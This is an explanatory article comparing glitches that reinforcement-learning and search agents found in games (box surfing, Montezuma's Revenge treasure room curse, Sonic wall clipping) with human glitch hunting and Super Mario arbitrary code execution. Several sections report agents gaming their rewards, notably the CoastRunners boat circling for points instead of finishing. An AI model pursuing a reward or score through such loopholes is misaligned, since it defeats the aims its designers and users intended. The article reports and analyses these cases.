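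*Garry's Mod*, a sandbox game built on the same engine, has a mode even closer to OpenAI's experiment. Facepunch Wiki's *Prop Hunt* describes it as a "classic hide-and-seek gamemode", in which one team disguises themselves as objects and the other hunts them. One server, Kordu, forbids "prop surfing", which its rules define as flying around the map by jumping on your own prop or stacking.

The name is also older than the OpenAI experiment. In *Prop Surfing*, a forum thread from May 2015, players on a game server debated whether to ban the practice. One thought it should be "reveled" in, while another considered it a problem only on maps with rooftops, where it gave a real advantage.

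The hiders in OpenAI's game could not change the rules, so they had to learn to lock the boxes. Human players developed other defences. A server's owners can ban the trick or install an add-on that blocks it.

### How alike are the two tricks?

Prop flying and box surfing have the same basic cause. In both, a player stands on an object while holding it, and the game lets the two move together without the opposite force that a real person would feel. In *Half-Life 2*, the game lifts the object to keep it near the player but evidently doesn't press the player down in return. In hide-and-seek, the agent pushes itself forwards without pushing the box back.

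A surfing agent slides across the floor under a steady push, while a prop-flying player has to keep jumping and can rise into the air. Prop flying also allows much finer control. A player can crouch to descend or hold a certain height, and can hover by balancing on the back edge of a long object. Players can even fall a long way without injury if they stay balanced on the object, because the game calculates the fall relative to the surface under their feet.

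The makers of *Half-Life 2* also seem to have been more alert to the problem. The old version made players drop an object after they had stood on it for about a second. The Valve Developer Community's *Creating simple pickup* shows another safeguard, code from the newer engine that stops players from picking up whatever they are standing on. A player in mid-jump isn't standing on anything, so this check wouldn't stop them from grabbing the object in the air. That may be why flying in the newer version involves grabbing the object again after each jump. OpenAI's program had no equivalent safeguard.

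The agents learned from their own games and had no recordings of human play, so they could not have copied the trick from *Half-Life 2* players. Separate discoveries like these may reveal something about how agents and humans search, depending on how many ways there are to find the same kind of fault.

Human players also launch themselves off ramps. In *Half-Life 2*, they run into a solid object at full speed and its slope throws them over an obstacle, a trick the *Tricks Text* calls collision boosting. It works best with objects shaped like ramps. In another trick, stuck jumping, players trap an object inside a closing door or a similar moving part. The game applies a large force to separate the overlapping objects, and a player who touches the trapped object can receive that force and shoot into the air. OpenAI's hiders also exploited contact between objects to get rid of ramps, but the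 short published description doesn't establish that the same fault was responsible.

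## What other glitches have agents found, and which were already known?

For years, researchers have trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari 2600 game, because ordinary agents score so little on it. Programs built to score higher have exploited three oddities in the game. One is probably a feature, one is a bug that players had already named, and one appears to be new.

The player controls an explorer called Panama Joe in a maze of rooms full of monsters, lava and laser gates. Joe has to find keys and unlock the way to a treasure room, according to a tool-assisted speedrunner on TASVideos. Once inside, he has a few seconds to collect treasure before he falls through the floor to the next level.

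Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, found that random actions in the game earn a reward about once every half a million steps. To reach the first key, the player's character, Joe, has to go down a ladder, down a rope and down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing this by accident is five small probabilities multiplied together.

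### The key that came back

Salimans and Chen made the problem easier by starting the agent close to where it could score points. They recorded one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes, and scored 71,500 in about 15 minutes. Training began near the end of this recording, where a few correct moves were enough to match the points scored in the rest of it. Whenever at least 20 percent of attempts did as well as the recording, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

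In a toy problem, an agent walks along a path of N squares. On each square, one action moves it forward and the other drops it off a cliff. If it always starts at the beginning, it needs about 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward by luck. If it starts next to the reward and works backwards, it needs about N steps to learn each square, or N² in total. For 20 squares, that is about 400 steps instead of a million.

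The trained agent scored 74,500. It mostly followed the recording but picked up more diamonds. After 4 minutes and 25 seconds, it exploited a key that had reappeared, which let it continue by a different route.

On the project's GitHub page, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, the researchers wrote that the agent learned to exploit "a flaw in the emulator". In the paper, Salimans and Chen called it a feature of the game "that was unknown to us".

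According to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, the key in the first room returns after a long enough wait, and some levels require the player to use that key more than once. The key's return is probably not an emulator fault, since players are unlikely to need a fault to advance.

Experienced players therefore probably knew about the key. Salimans and Chen called themselves novices and noted that experts playing without any tools had scored more than ten times as much as their recording. Their surprise is weak evidence of what other people knew, as was the surprise at DQN's tunnel in *Breakout*.

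It is also unclear how well the agent could have used the key under other conditions. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to 10,000. A delay of up to 30 actions at the start lowered the score much less. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) also reports that some training runs failed altogether. Later agents used the key more deliberately. Some of the best policies in the *Decoupling* experiments walk back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returns, which can be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms.

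### Go-Explore and the treasure room curse

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, did without a human recording. Their program keeps an archive of the places it has reached. For each place, it stores a save state, the actions that led there and the score so far. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a place from the archive, usually one that it has rarely picked or visited.
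2. It loads the save state.
3. It presses random buttons for up to 100 steps of four frames each, with a 95 percent chance at each step of repeating the previous action.
4. It adds any new places to the archive. If it has reached a known place with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry.

The program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few levels of brightness. It treats two moments as the same place if their shrunken images match.

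This part of the method uses no neural network. The program works much like a TAS author, except that it presses buttons at random. Loading a save state takes it straight back to a distant room. An ordinary agent has to play its way there before it can try anything new, and a single random move on the way can kill it.

The resulting paths depend on the game doing exactly the same thing every time. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to crossing a busy road on foot. If the cars always come at the same moments, a search can find a safe way across, but nobody could rely on it in real traffic. The researchers therefore used the paths as recordings for Salimans and Chen's backward method, and trained a network on a version of the game with random delays and repeated actions.

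In the main test without knowledge of the game's layout, 57 of 100 searches completed the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring path used a bug that stops Joe from falling out of the treasure room. He can stay there indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

The treasure room bug was much easier to find than the *Q\*bert* agent's bug, which turned up in only one of six training runs. The archive probably helped. A path that triggers the bug reaches places in the treasure room with higher and higher scores, so it replaces the older paths to those places. Each replacement also resets the count of how often the program has picked that place, which makes the program more likely to pick it again. One lucky sequence can therefore lead to many more searches from the treasure room.

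Ecoffet and colleagues treated the bug as already known, calling it "little-known", using its existing name, the "treasure room curse", and citing a list on the Atari Compendium. The site's *Montezuma's Revenge* page credits the trick to Enrique Rodriguez. If the player enters the treasure room and keeps pushing against the right-hand side until the music stops, Joe, the player's character, won't fall through the floor. He can then collect enough treasure to push the score past a million, where the counter rolls over, but he can never leave.

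Atarimania's *Montezuma's Revenge* page gives the same instructions in almost the same words, so it probably isn't an independent report. The Compendium's entry has no date, but the researchers cited the list as of 2018, the year they announced their first results. A person very probably found the bug before the program did, but the surviving record doesn't show how much earlier.

Rodriguez's version is also easier to reuse. A player can follow the instructions without matching anyone else's timing exactly, whereas Go-Explore's archive holds a long series of button presses. Judging from the instructions, the glitch may occur because the game checks Joe's position or movement only when the music stops, and never again if he is pushing against the wall. Nobody seems to have confirmed this from the code.

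### What Go-Explore scored without the curse

Before training the network, the researchers removed paths affected by the bug because it would have inflated the network's scores. Since the bug traps Joe in the room, they discarded every path that had not reached the highest level in its archive.

They also tested a version that was given some knowledge of the game. It identified places by Joe's position, the room, the level and the keys he was carrying, rather than by comparing small grey images. It searched more often from the highest level it had reached, so it spent less time in earlier treasure rooms, and none of its highest-scoring paths used the curse.

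*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature* in 2021, reports the team's results with a later, improved version of the method.

| Trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score without game knowledge | 43,763 | 43,791 |
| Mean score with game knowledge | 666,474 | 1,731,645 |
| Scores with no time limit | 18,003,200 in the best run | often over 40 million for one agent |

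The human record at the time was 1,219,200. The scores with game knowledge are so high because every level after the third is nearly identical to it, so an agent that can reliably finish the third level can keep going. The best run in 2019 completed 1,441 levels in the equivalent of 28.7 hours of play.

To measure such scores, the researchers had to fix an emulator fault that stopped the score from going above a million. The same limit may affect their result on *Q\*bert*, where the search averaged 999,975 points over five runs, so all five must have ended at or very near the limit. The average does not show whether the runs used the blinking pyramid, the other known bug or ordinary play.

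### A bug with no earlier record

The tree search in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* also works from save states, but it runs many copies of the game side by side. Each copy plays a few random moves. The program then picks the copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar situation, and loads that copy's state into every copy in which Joe has died.

The paper includes a calculation showing why copying the survivors helps. Suppose a player has to choose the correct branch instead of a trap D times in a row. A single player choosing at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴰ, which is about one in a billion if D is 30.

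Now suppose that many players start together and that two-thirds of those in traps die at each step. If a fraction x is on the right path, half of them stay on it, giving x/2. The survivors make up x + (1 − x)/3 of the total. After the program replaces the dead with copies of survivors, the fraction on the right path is

(x/2) / (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x / (2 + 4x)

Starting from 1, this gives 1/2, 3/8, 9/28 and so on, and never falls below 1/4. A large enough group therefore keeps about a quarter of its players on the right path, however long the path is. A different arrangement of traps could defeat the method, but the example shows how a search can reach situations that separate random attempts would almost never reach.

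In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the search found a bug in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. If Joe, carrying a key, jumps left from the rope on the right and touches the skull's platform, the key disappears and he earns points. The key in the first room comes back, so he can fetch it and repeat the trick forever.

Opening a locked door also uses up a key and earns points, so the game may be treating the platform as a door, but this is only a guess.

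The paper calls the bug "previously undocumented", and the Atari Compendium's page on the game doesn't mention it. This is only limited evidence that no player had found it. A speedrunner has no reason to throw away a key, and a player who wants unlimited points can use the treasure room. Someone could also have lost a key there without working out why. Still, no earlier report has surfaced, so this is one of the better candidates for a glitch that an agent found first in a game people had played for decades.

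The researchers treated the bug as a nuisance. Whenever the program earned points, they had it check whether Joe was in the middle room and had just jumped off the rope. If so, it marked that copy of the game as dead and replaced it. Ecoffet and colleagues had likewise filtered out the treasure room curse. Other teams may have removed similar bugs without describing them, so agents have probably found more than the published cases show.

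### A shortcut that the search ruled out

Speedrunners have found that dying on purpose can save time in the same game, a trick Go-Explore could not have found. When Joe dies, he returns to where he entered the room, which is sometimes faster than walking back. Lobsterzelda uses five deliberate deaths in a tool-assisted run that finishes all three levels in about three minutes. According to the discussion on TASVideos, another player, Spikestuff, pointed out one of the places where this saves time.

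Ecoffet and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as Joe lost a life, partly to avoid confusing the code that tracked which room he was in. They also reasoned that death in this game is "a strict waste of time" because it only takes him back to a place he has already been. That makes sense for a search for new places, but it's wrong for a speedrun, where getting back to an old place quickly can be useful.

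The researchers did allow deaths in *Pitfall*, another Atari game. There, a character who enters a room from the right and dies soon afterwards reappears on the left, past any hazards in between.

Human players also know a much bigger glitch in other versions of *Montezuma's Revenge*. On the Commodore 64 and the Sega Master System, pressing up and down together at the end of a ladder lets Joe climb through the air and skip most of the game. Lobsterzelda reports that it doesn't work on the Atari 2600, so the agents could not have found it.

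### Murphy's Nintendo programs

Several years earlier, Tom Murphy had built software that exploited console games. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a general way to automate games for Nintendo's 1980s console using two programs, learnfun and playfun.

Learnfun works out what counts as progress from a recording of a person playing. The data it records include the number of coins and how far right Mario has gone, according to Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros*. Murphy compares lists of such numbers in lexicographic order, as in a dictionary, so the first number that differs determines which list ranks higher. If a list gives the level and then Mario's position, (2, 5) counts as further along than (1, 200) because the level is compared first.

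Playfun then searches for button presses that increase these values. The "time travel" in Murphy's full title refers to returning to earlier moments in the game, as a TAS author does with save states. According to *Learnfun and Playfun*, Strange Loop's summary of a conference talk by Murphy, the method works on dozens of games without modification.

FlowingData's *Computer program learns to play classic Nintendo games* (2015) reports that the program finds and exploits glitches. The article doesn't identify them, so we can't tell from it whether players already knew about them. They may well have, since *Super Mario Bros.* had been out for 28 years by then and had attracted many glitch hunters.

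Playfun's best-known trick was to pause *Tetris* just before losing and never resume. This kept the game from getting worse, but it wasn't a glitch, because the pause button worked as intended.

### The wall in *Sonic*

In 2018, OpenAI ran a contest for agents that play *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. *Retro Contest*, the announcement by Hesse, Schulman and colleagues, showed an agent that had learned to slip through a level's walls, which let it keep moving right and raised its score. They had trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method.

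The researchers presented this as an example of odd behaviour caused by a particular reward, but it also depended on a fault in the game. A reward for moving right gives an agent a reason to push against a wall, but the agent can only pass through if the collision code is faulty.

It is unclear whether *Sonic* players already knew this glitch. The short description omits the exact place and how the agent got into the wall, so it isn't enough to match the glitch with a known trick. Players could plausibly have found it earlier, since the games had been popular for more than 20 years. The example was OpenAI's own, not a contest entry.

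Agents in the contest had less to gain from learning glitches that work in only one place. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which introduced the *Sonic* benchmark, describes training an agent on some levels and testing it on others. A weak spot in one wall would be of little use in a level with different walls, though a general method of getting through walls could still help.

The best contest entry scored 4,692 points out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced the results, says that the top teams tuned or extended existing learning methods rather than relying on tricks specific to the contest. Their agents may still have used glitches, because a general learning method can find one without its designers' help.

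### When the reward is at fault

The circling boat in *CoastRunners* belongs in a separate category because the agent didn't need a glitch. OpenAI reports that circling earned more points than anyone could get by finishing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. There is a known way to do this safely. The designer gives every situation s a value Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the boat goes through situations A, B and C and returns to A, its extra reward, ignoring any discount for delay, is

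(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Going in circles therefore earns nothing extra. The targets in *CoastRunners* paid out on every lap, so circling could be worth more than finishing.

OpenAI's researchers had taken these rewards from the game's own score rather than designing them. Human players could see that the aim was to finish, but the agent's only information about the aim was the points.

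OpenAI suggested showing the agent how people play, asking people to rate its behaviour, or letting it learn from many racing games what such games usually reward. All three would change what the agent learns to pursue without changing the game. They could also discourage an agent from using a real glitch, but they wouldn't remove it.

OpenAI did not report whether any player had already tried circling in the lagoon. The human scores it used for comparison are little evidence either way, since people trying to win a race would have no reason to stay there.

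Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples mixes game bugs with cases like *CoastRunners*, so counting every entry as a glitch would greatly exaggerate how many bugs agents have found in games.

### Agents built to find bugs

The agents described so far all found glitches while trying to do something else. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that programs like theirs could also help developers find bugs before releasing a game. Game companies have explored this idea.

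In 2019, researchers working with the Chinese company NetEase introduced Wuji, a testing system that trains a group of agents both to make progress in a game and to explore it. An agent that only explores may never reach a bug behind a difficult fight, and one that only tries to win may ignore most of the game. The *Q\*bert* bug shows why both matter, since the agent had to complete the first round before it could trigger the bug.

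Wuji also checks for signs of a bug, such as a crash or a character that can't move, so it can report bugs that earn no points.

In tests on two commercial games, Wuji found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. This is good evidence that the bugs were new to the developers, though a player could have noticed them earlier. To design the system, the researchers had studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games. These counts can't be used to compare agents with human testers, because the larger collection did not come from an equal amount of testing on the same games.

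In related work published in 2020 and 2021, Electronic Arts researchers trained agents to supplement scripted tests and later rewarded them for reaching parts of a game world they had rarely visited. Such exploration can reveal gaps in walls and places where a character gets stuck. The experiments used environments set up for the research, so they are better evidence of how thoroughly an agent can explore than of how many unknown bugs it would find in a finished game.

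The table lists the cases by date. "Known before" means known to players, except in the Wuji row, where the evidence is about what the developers knew.

| Game | Method | What the program exploited or found | True glitch? | Known before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo console games | Learnfun and playfun, 2013 | Glitches that FlowingData does not identify | Reported as such | Unclear |
| *CoastRunners* | Reinforcement learning, 2016 | Targets that reappear and give points each time | No, the reward was at fault | Unclear |
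| *Sonic the Hedgehog* | PPO, 2018 | Walls that the character can slip through | Yes | Unclear, but plausible |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Training backwards from a recording, 2018 | A key that reappears | Probably not | Probably |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Go-Explore, 2019 | Endless treasure in a room Joe can't leave | Yes | Very probably, as the Atari Compendium credits a player |
| Two commercial games | Wuji, 2019 | Three bugs | Yes | Not by the developers |
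| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Tree search, 2026 | Points for touching a platform with a key | Yes | No earlier record found |

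## How do human glitch hunters find glitches?

Human glitch hunters document their discoveries in forum posts, video clips and the notes that TAS authors publish with their runs, but rarely in anything like a training log. Nobody seems to have counted how many discoveries were accidental and how many came from a deliberate search, so the evidence is anecdotal.

The closest thing to data is a list in the TASVideos thread *Your glitch discoveries*. MUGG, who started the thread, listed 17 bugs, mostly in Game Boy games, because people kept asking how MUGG had found them. Seven discoveries began by chance, including one that MUGG only half remembers. Six came from deliberate testing or from noticing a small irregularity and following it up. Three bugs were already known or came from other people, and MUGG gives no origin for the last. The list relies on one person's memory and omits bugs MUGG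 thought too minor, so the proportions may be quite different for other hunters.

### Accidents

While playing around after a livestreamed speedrun of *Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga*, MUGG stumbled on a glitch, didn't know what had happened and dismissed it. The glitch turned up again during work on a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS). This time MUGG experimented with it, which led to another glitch, then to a way of teleporting by whole screens, and finally to a skip of half the game, one of MUGG's biggest finds.

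Hunters play in strange ways, so they also have accidents that ordinary players are unlikely to have. One contributor to the thread found several glitches while trying to perfect a jump or a turn. The same person found another glitch in *Monster House* after forgetting to switch off a tool that holds buttons down, which sent the character off a cliff. Someone else found a way to kill the final boss of *Wizards & Warriors III* instantly because a web page had wrongly suggested that the fight required every costume in the game.

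*Submission #10721* (ChucJo, 2026) presents a TAS of *Solar Jetman*, a Nintendo game in which the player flies a pod that can tow objects on a tether. ChucJo knew the game well and had already made other runs of it, but found the new glitch "by complete accident" during speedrun attempts.

The glitch depends on an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current routine, run another and then return. When the pod touches an item that certain enemies drop, the program erases the item's score value and then the item itself. If an interrupt arrives between those two steps, the item remains without a score value, and the pod can tow it. When the item later disappears, the tether still points to its place in memory. The next object the program loads into that place becomes attached to the tether, even from the other side of a wall.

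ChucJo compares this to stale reference manipulation, a well-known glitch in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* in which the game also keeps using a reference to something it has removed. ChucJo seems to have used the comparison to explain the glitch rather than to find it.

Experience with *Solar Jetman* probably mattered more. Two other tricks in the run also rely on an interrupt between two steps. One duplicates a warp, with the copy leading to a later planet, and the other deletes one of the boss's eyes. ChucJo therefore knew this kind of fault and could work out a fairly consistent way to trigger the new one, with seven bullets and two or three enemies in play. Having that many objects presumably helps by giving the processor more to do, which makes an interrupt during a collision more likely.

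### Testing and measuring

MUGG mainly advises glitch hunters to make two events happen at the same time, such as dying while pausing, talking to someone while reaching the edge of an area, or dying while collecting an item. Programmers usually write and test the routine for each event separately, so the combinations get less attention. In *Bubble Ghost*, MUGG made the bubble burst just as it reached an exit. The game had already updated the bubble's respawn point, but the bubble was still in the old room, so it reappeared on the wrong side.

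According to a TASVideos page on the *Mega Man X* games, many dialogue bugs also come from event scripts that interfere with each other. In *Mega Man X2*, a script that gives control back to the player can run when the player already has control and is in the middle of a rising punch, which makes the character invincible. The page lists at least four places where this works, three of them too far out of the way to help a speedrunner.

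Some glitches are easier to see in the game's memory than on the screen. Emulators can display a chosen memory value while the game runs. In *Trip World*, MUGG watched the character's horizontal speed and noticed that the length of a pause affected it. The game reduces the speed only on every sixteenth frame, so a player who pauses on those frames never slows down.

Speedrunners of *Trip World* had also asked MUGG to look for ways through walls. Certain enemies push the character sideways and increase its speed for a single frame, which is sometimes enough to force it into a wall. A person watching the screen would easily miss a change that lasts a sixtieth of a second, but it is easy to see when the speed is displayed as a number.

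Glitch hunters can find methods that work by testing, even when they can't fully explain the results. In the thread *Mega Man X2 crystal lag glitch (can it be done on BizHawk?)*, players discuss how to skip a miniboss fight in Crystal Snail's level. The TASVideos page had described the skip on a real console with one weapon, the charged Silk Shot, and reported that it apparently didn't work in the emulator Snes9x. A contributor to the thread tried different weapons and moves in two emulators and found six that worked in BizHawk, four of which also worked in Snes9x 1.43. All six seemed to move the character through the area faster, slow the game down or fill the screen with objects. The contributor had "no idea" why the other two failed in Snes9x.

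Persistence can also lead to a glitch when a more knowledgeable partner thinks the search is pointless. In *Super Mario Land 2*, players could reach an area where the game displays its own memory as blocks, so that breaking a block changes a value. Andymac, who had mapped the area for MUGG, kept insisting that it was useless. MUGG kept breaking blocks, saw the screen flash and the gravity change, and eventually found a block that completed the level.

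### Ideas that come before the glitch

In other cases the finder has a reason to expect the glitch. One contributor to the thread wanted to use a diagonal bumper in *Sonic Advance* to gain height without being thrown sideways. They knew that one character's midair attack sets horizontal speed to zero, so they tried it right after the bounce and got the shortcut.

Glitch hunters can also get ideas from other games. Another contributor reports that pressing opposite directions in the same frame moves the character to the wrong place in both *Jungle Hunt* on the Commodore 64 and *Beetlejuice* on Nintendo's console. Ordinary controllers prevent this combination, so programmers had little reason to deal with it. According to Nintendo Wire (2025), Kosmic, a leading *Super Mario Bros.* speedrunner, reached glitched levels in the game's Japanese sequel by a method similar to the one that leads to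 the Minus World.

The best example of prediction is the crystal storage glitch in *Mega Man X2*, which is separate from the miniboss skip and lets a player skip a level. According to Unsung's *But obviously, that’s just silly stuff*, a summary of a video by Karl Jobst, players first proposed that the glitch was theoretically possible. Someone then saw it in a modified emulator, a TAS confirmed it, and eventually a person performed it by hand. The process took many years, and relative newcomers did much of the work.

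The glitch involves a race condition, where the result depends on which of two events happens first. A modified emulator can produce timings that the real machine never would, so seeing the glitch there didn't prove that it could happen on the real machine. The tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) showed that a sequence of button presses could trigger it. Unsung also mentions "dumb luck", so the glitch wasn't found through theory alone.

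Glitch hunters often get such theories from a disassembly, which is a game's machine code translated into readable instructions. More often, they use the disassembly to explain something that has already happened. The most thoroughly documented case of both uses began with a crash.

### A crash in *The Lost Levels*

On 13 March 2025, a player called LuigiSidekick posted clips of the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2*, known outside Japan as *The Lost Levels*. LuigiSidekick was playing on a Nintendo Switch, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip* (2025). In one clip, Mario falls into lava beside a wall in World 8-4, the last level, and the game stops with an error message.

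Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* explains that such a clip interests glitch hunters because a crash may be a sign of a fault that players can use. In the best case, the fault leads to arbitrary code execution (ACE).

A game's program is a series of numbers in memory, which the processor reads as instructions. Other parts of memory hold numbers that change during play, such as Mario's position and his coin count. *Submission #10076* (8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a value called the program counter holds the location of the processor's next instruction. If a fault points the program counter at the numbers that change during play, the processor will try to run them as instructions. This usually crashes the game, but a player who can control enough of those numbers can turn them into a working program.

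Controller inputs are the easiest numbers for a player to set. The game stores each controller's state as a single byte, with one bit per button, so the right combination of buttons can produce any byte value, including the code for every instruction the processor can run.

Simplistic6502 came across the clip on 28 March in a chat server for Nintendo programmers and traced the crash to a routine that makes room for large enemies. Fifteen days had passed, not several weeks as GamesRadar+ wrote. *Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) describes the fault. Addresses and byte values are in base 16, which programmers mark with a dollar sign.

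1. The game has six slots for enemies and other objects, and a list with one byte per slot. Zero means that the slot is free.
2. A long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, needs two slots. To place its second half, the program searches the list for a zero, but it doesn't stop at the end of the list.
3. If the first half takes the last free slot, the program continues into the memory after the list. It finds an unused byte there and fills it, which has no visible effect.
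4. If this happens again, that byte is no longer zero, so the search continues into another list that gives each enemy's type. A green Koopa Troopa is type zero. The program mistakes it for a free slot and overwrites it with $84, a type that doesn't exist.
5. The program looks up the routine for this enemy, reads past the end of its table and sends the processor to address $0747, among the game's variables.

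World 8-4 is suitable because it is a maze. If Mario takes a wrong route, he returns to an earlier part of the level and can meet the same firebar again.

threecreepio found a way to get from the crash to the ending. The processor reads the following values:

| Address | What the game normally stores there | How the run uses it |
|---|---|---|
| $0747 | A timer that starts when Mario is hurt | $FE, an instruction three bytes long |
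| $0748 and $0749 | Coins collected in the level, then a constant zero | The rest of that instruction |
| $074A | Buttons on controller 1 | $6C, an instruction to jump to a stored address |
| $074B and $074C | Buttons on controller 2, then a constant zero | $008D, the place that holds the address |

Mario has to take damage because the timer is zero until he does, and the processor reads zero as a "break" instruction. Two breaks in a row would take the processor to the byte for controller 2's buttons. So until Mario is hurt, the run holds B and Select on that controller. This sets the byte to $60, the instruction to return from a routine, and the game continues normally.

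The values at $8D and $8E are the horizontal positions of Mario's two fireballs, which the run places at $81 and $AA. This processor stores the lower half of an address first, so the two values form the address $AA81. That address is inside the routine for touching the axe at the end of Bowser's bridge, so the game starts its ending.

Kosmic posted a clip of threecreepio's method on 29 March, one day after Simplistic6502 had seen the crash. The first full TAS followed on 1 April, with a time of 7 minutes and 44.8 seconds. According to *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026), it was made by web2000, who is apparently the same person as alexyweb. LuigiSidekick also received a credit, despite having caused the crash by accident, and wrote "How the hell did I do that?" after hearing what it had led to.

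Once the team understood the fault, they could look for other ways to use it. SBDWolf and threecreepio worked out a method in which Mario collects exactly 96 coins, because 96 is $60 in hexadecimal, which serves as the return instruction. An improved run in February 2026 cut nine frames from the original time. HappyLee and colleagues report that this run is 19.25 seconds faster than the fastest TAS without ACE. Players still know how to trigger the glitch only in World 8-4.

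The explanation also let glitch hunters correctly predict that the method would work in another game. In their notes, last edited in April 2025, alexyweb and colleagues wrote that *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a 1986 promotional game for a Japanese radio show, was vulnerable because its World 8-4 is nearly identical. They added that the method would need enemy type $83 there instead of $84. In December, 8BitPlumber and colleagues submitted a run that used this type. The last digit depends on the slot the firebar occupies, so they cleared slot 3 for it.

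### A year on the original game

The original *Super Mario Bros.* has the same fault, but alexyweb and colleagues wrote that no level could produce a glitched enemy. They thought that even if one did, the cartridge would probably crash, because its break instruction leads to an endless loop. In the notes to the eventual run, threecreepio recalls being confident that ACE was impossible but deciding to check.

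threecreepio concentrated on the version for the Famicom Disk System, a disk drive that Nintendo sold in Japan for its console. The break instruction doesn't crash this version. Its Minus World also differs from the endless level on the cartridge, because players can finish it. In World -1, the program reads some of its own code as a list of enemies, and this fills the level with them. They include several Bowsers, who take up two slots each, like long firebars.

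On 30 March 2025, threecreepio and AndrewG considered whether an older trick called the vine glitch could rearrange these enemies. It couldn't, but the attempt showed threecreepio how many enemies there were. threecreepio then made a modified copy of the game for browsing the level data and, between April and October, tried every combination of enemies the game would produce. World -1 is underwater, where Mario can't stomp on enemies and enemies don't turn around when they bump into each other. The Koopas never appeared where threecreepio needed them, and the later Bowsers were too far away to reach in time.

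At the end of the year, threecreepio asked other experts for help, and on Christmas Day a group chat began with Kosmic, Lain and Simplistic6502. Time Extension credits Kosmic with assembling a research team, but threecreepio had already been working on the problem for nine months.

The breakthrough came while threecreepio and Kosmic were discussing why the glitch didn't work. It would be possible if the level's only Goomba walked to the right. Then threecreepio remembered that Goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles after a player has beaten the game once. A Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands, and the one in this level starts high above the ground. If Mario stands on the right, the beetle walks towards Bowser and fills the last free slot.

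With no green Koopa in memory, the program finds no zero in the list of enemy types and continues to a byte that stores what the player is doing. On the ground, this byte is zero. Simplistic6502 worked out what happens when the program replaces it with $84, or 132. To find the matching routine, the program doubles the number, because each address takes two bytes. A byte can't hold more than 255, so

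2 × 132 − 256 = 8 = 2 × 4

and 132 has the same effect as 4. The table has entries only for 0 to 3, so the program reads past the end and jumps to $2060.

That address belongs to the picture processing unit (PPU), the chip that draws the screen. The value the processor reads there depends on what the PPU is doing at that moment, and threecreepio thought the address was probably unusable. But OnehundredthCoin got in touch after hearing Kosmic say on a livestream that ACE was extremely close but impossible. He had recently written an emulator test that measured what the processor reads from one of these PPU addresses at every step of drawing a line.

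OnehundredthCoin worked out that, in this situation, the processor would read the same number, the height of a nearby Blooper, three times in a row. Players can lure this squid up and down, so the team could choose one instruction, as long as all its bytes were identical.

He tested all 256 values by running a copy of the game's memory in his own emulator. About 20 of them changed something potentially useful, and threecreepio looked up each change in the disassembly. A disk game runs from memory that it can overwrite, so these instructions could alter the program. One of them broke the scrolling routine and sent the processor to within 20 bytes of some stored controller inputs, but the team could not get it any further.

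Simplistic6502 then pointed out that playing as Luigi would shift some of the changes by one byte. Among the new options, threecreepio found one that replaced an instruction in the routine for power-ups, such as mushrooms. The new instruction puts an extra byte on the stack, where the processor keeps the addresses it has to return to. Once a power-up finishes rising from its block, the processor uses that byte as part of a return address and jumps to $0F34. The console makes the same memory available at several addresses, so $0F34 is the same location as $0734, just before the controller inputs that the *Lost Levels* run had used. Fifteen minutes after testing the change, threecreepio had a controllable form of ACE.

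Players had known several of the facts behind this discovery for years, such as the change from Goombas to Buzzy Beetles. Nobody had a reason to combine them until the crash in the sequel showed what to look for. Testing all 256 values worked because the team had already reduced the problem to a single byte. Speedrunners also run much larger automated searches.

In the finished run, the player completes the Minus World to unlock the harder second quest, changes to Luigi, returns to World -1 and triggers the fault with two Bowsers. The game crashes, but the altered instruction remains after the player presses reset. The player then starts in World 3-1 and hits the first power-up block.

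Twelve frames of controller input, a fifth of a second, are enough to set up the ending. The program numbers the worlds from zero, so World 3 is stored as 2, and the ending requires 7. The inputs add one to get 3, double it to get 6 and add one again to get 7. HappyLee saved two frames by placing Mario and a Koopa shell so that their positions supplied one of the addresses.

The run takes 5 minutes and 15 seconds, about 30 seconds longer than the record for finishing the game normally, according to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*. Kosmic said the point was "the achievement of making it possible and solving it". threecreepio has also published a toolkit that uses the first few inputs to build a small program, which then reads a longer program from the controller. In principle, a player could load a different game this way.

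### Which versions and consoles does it work on?

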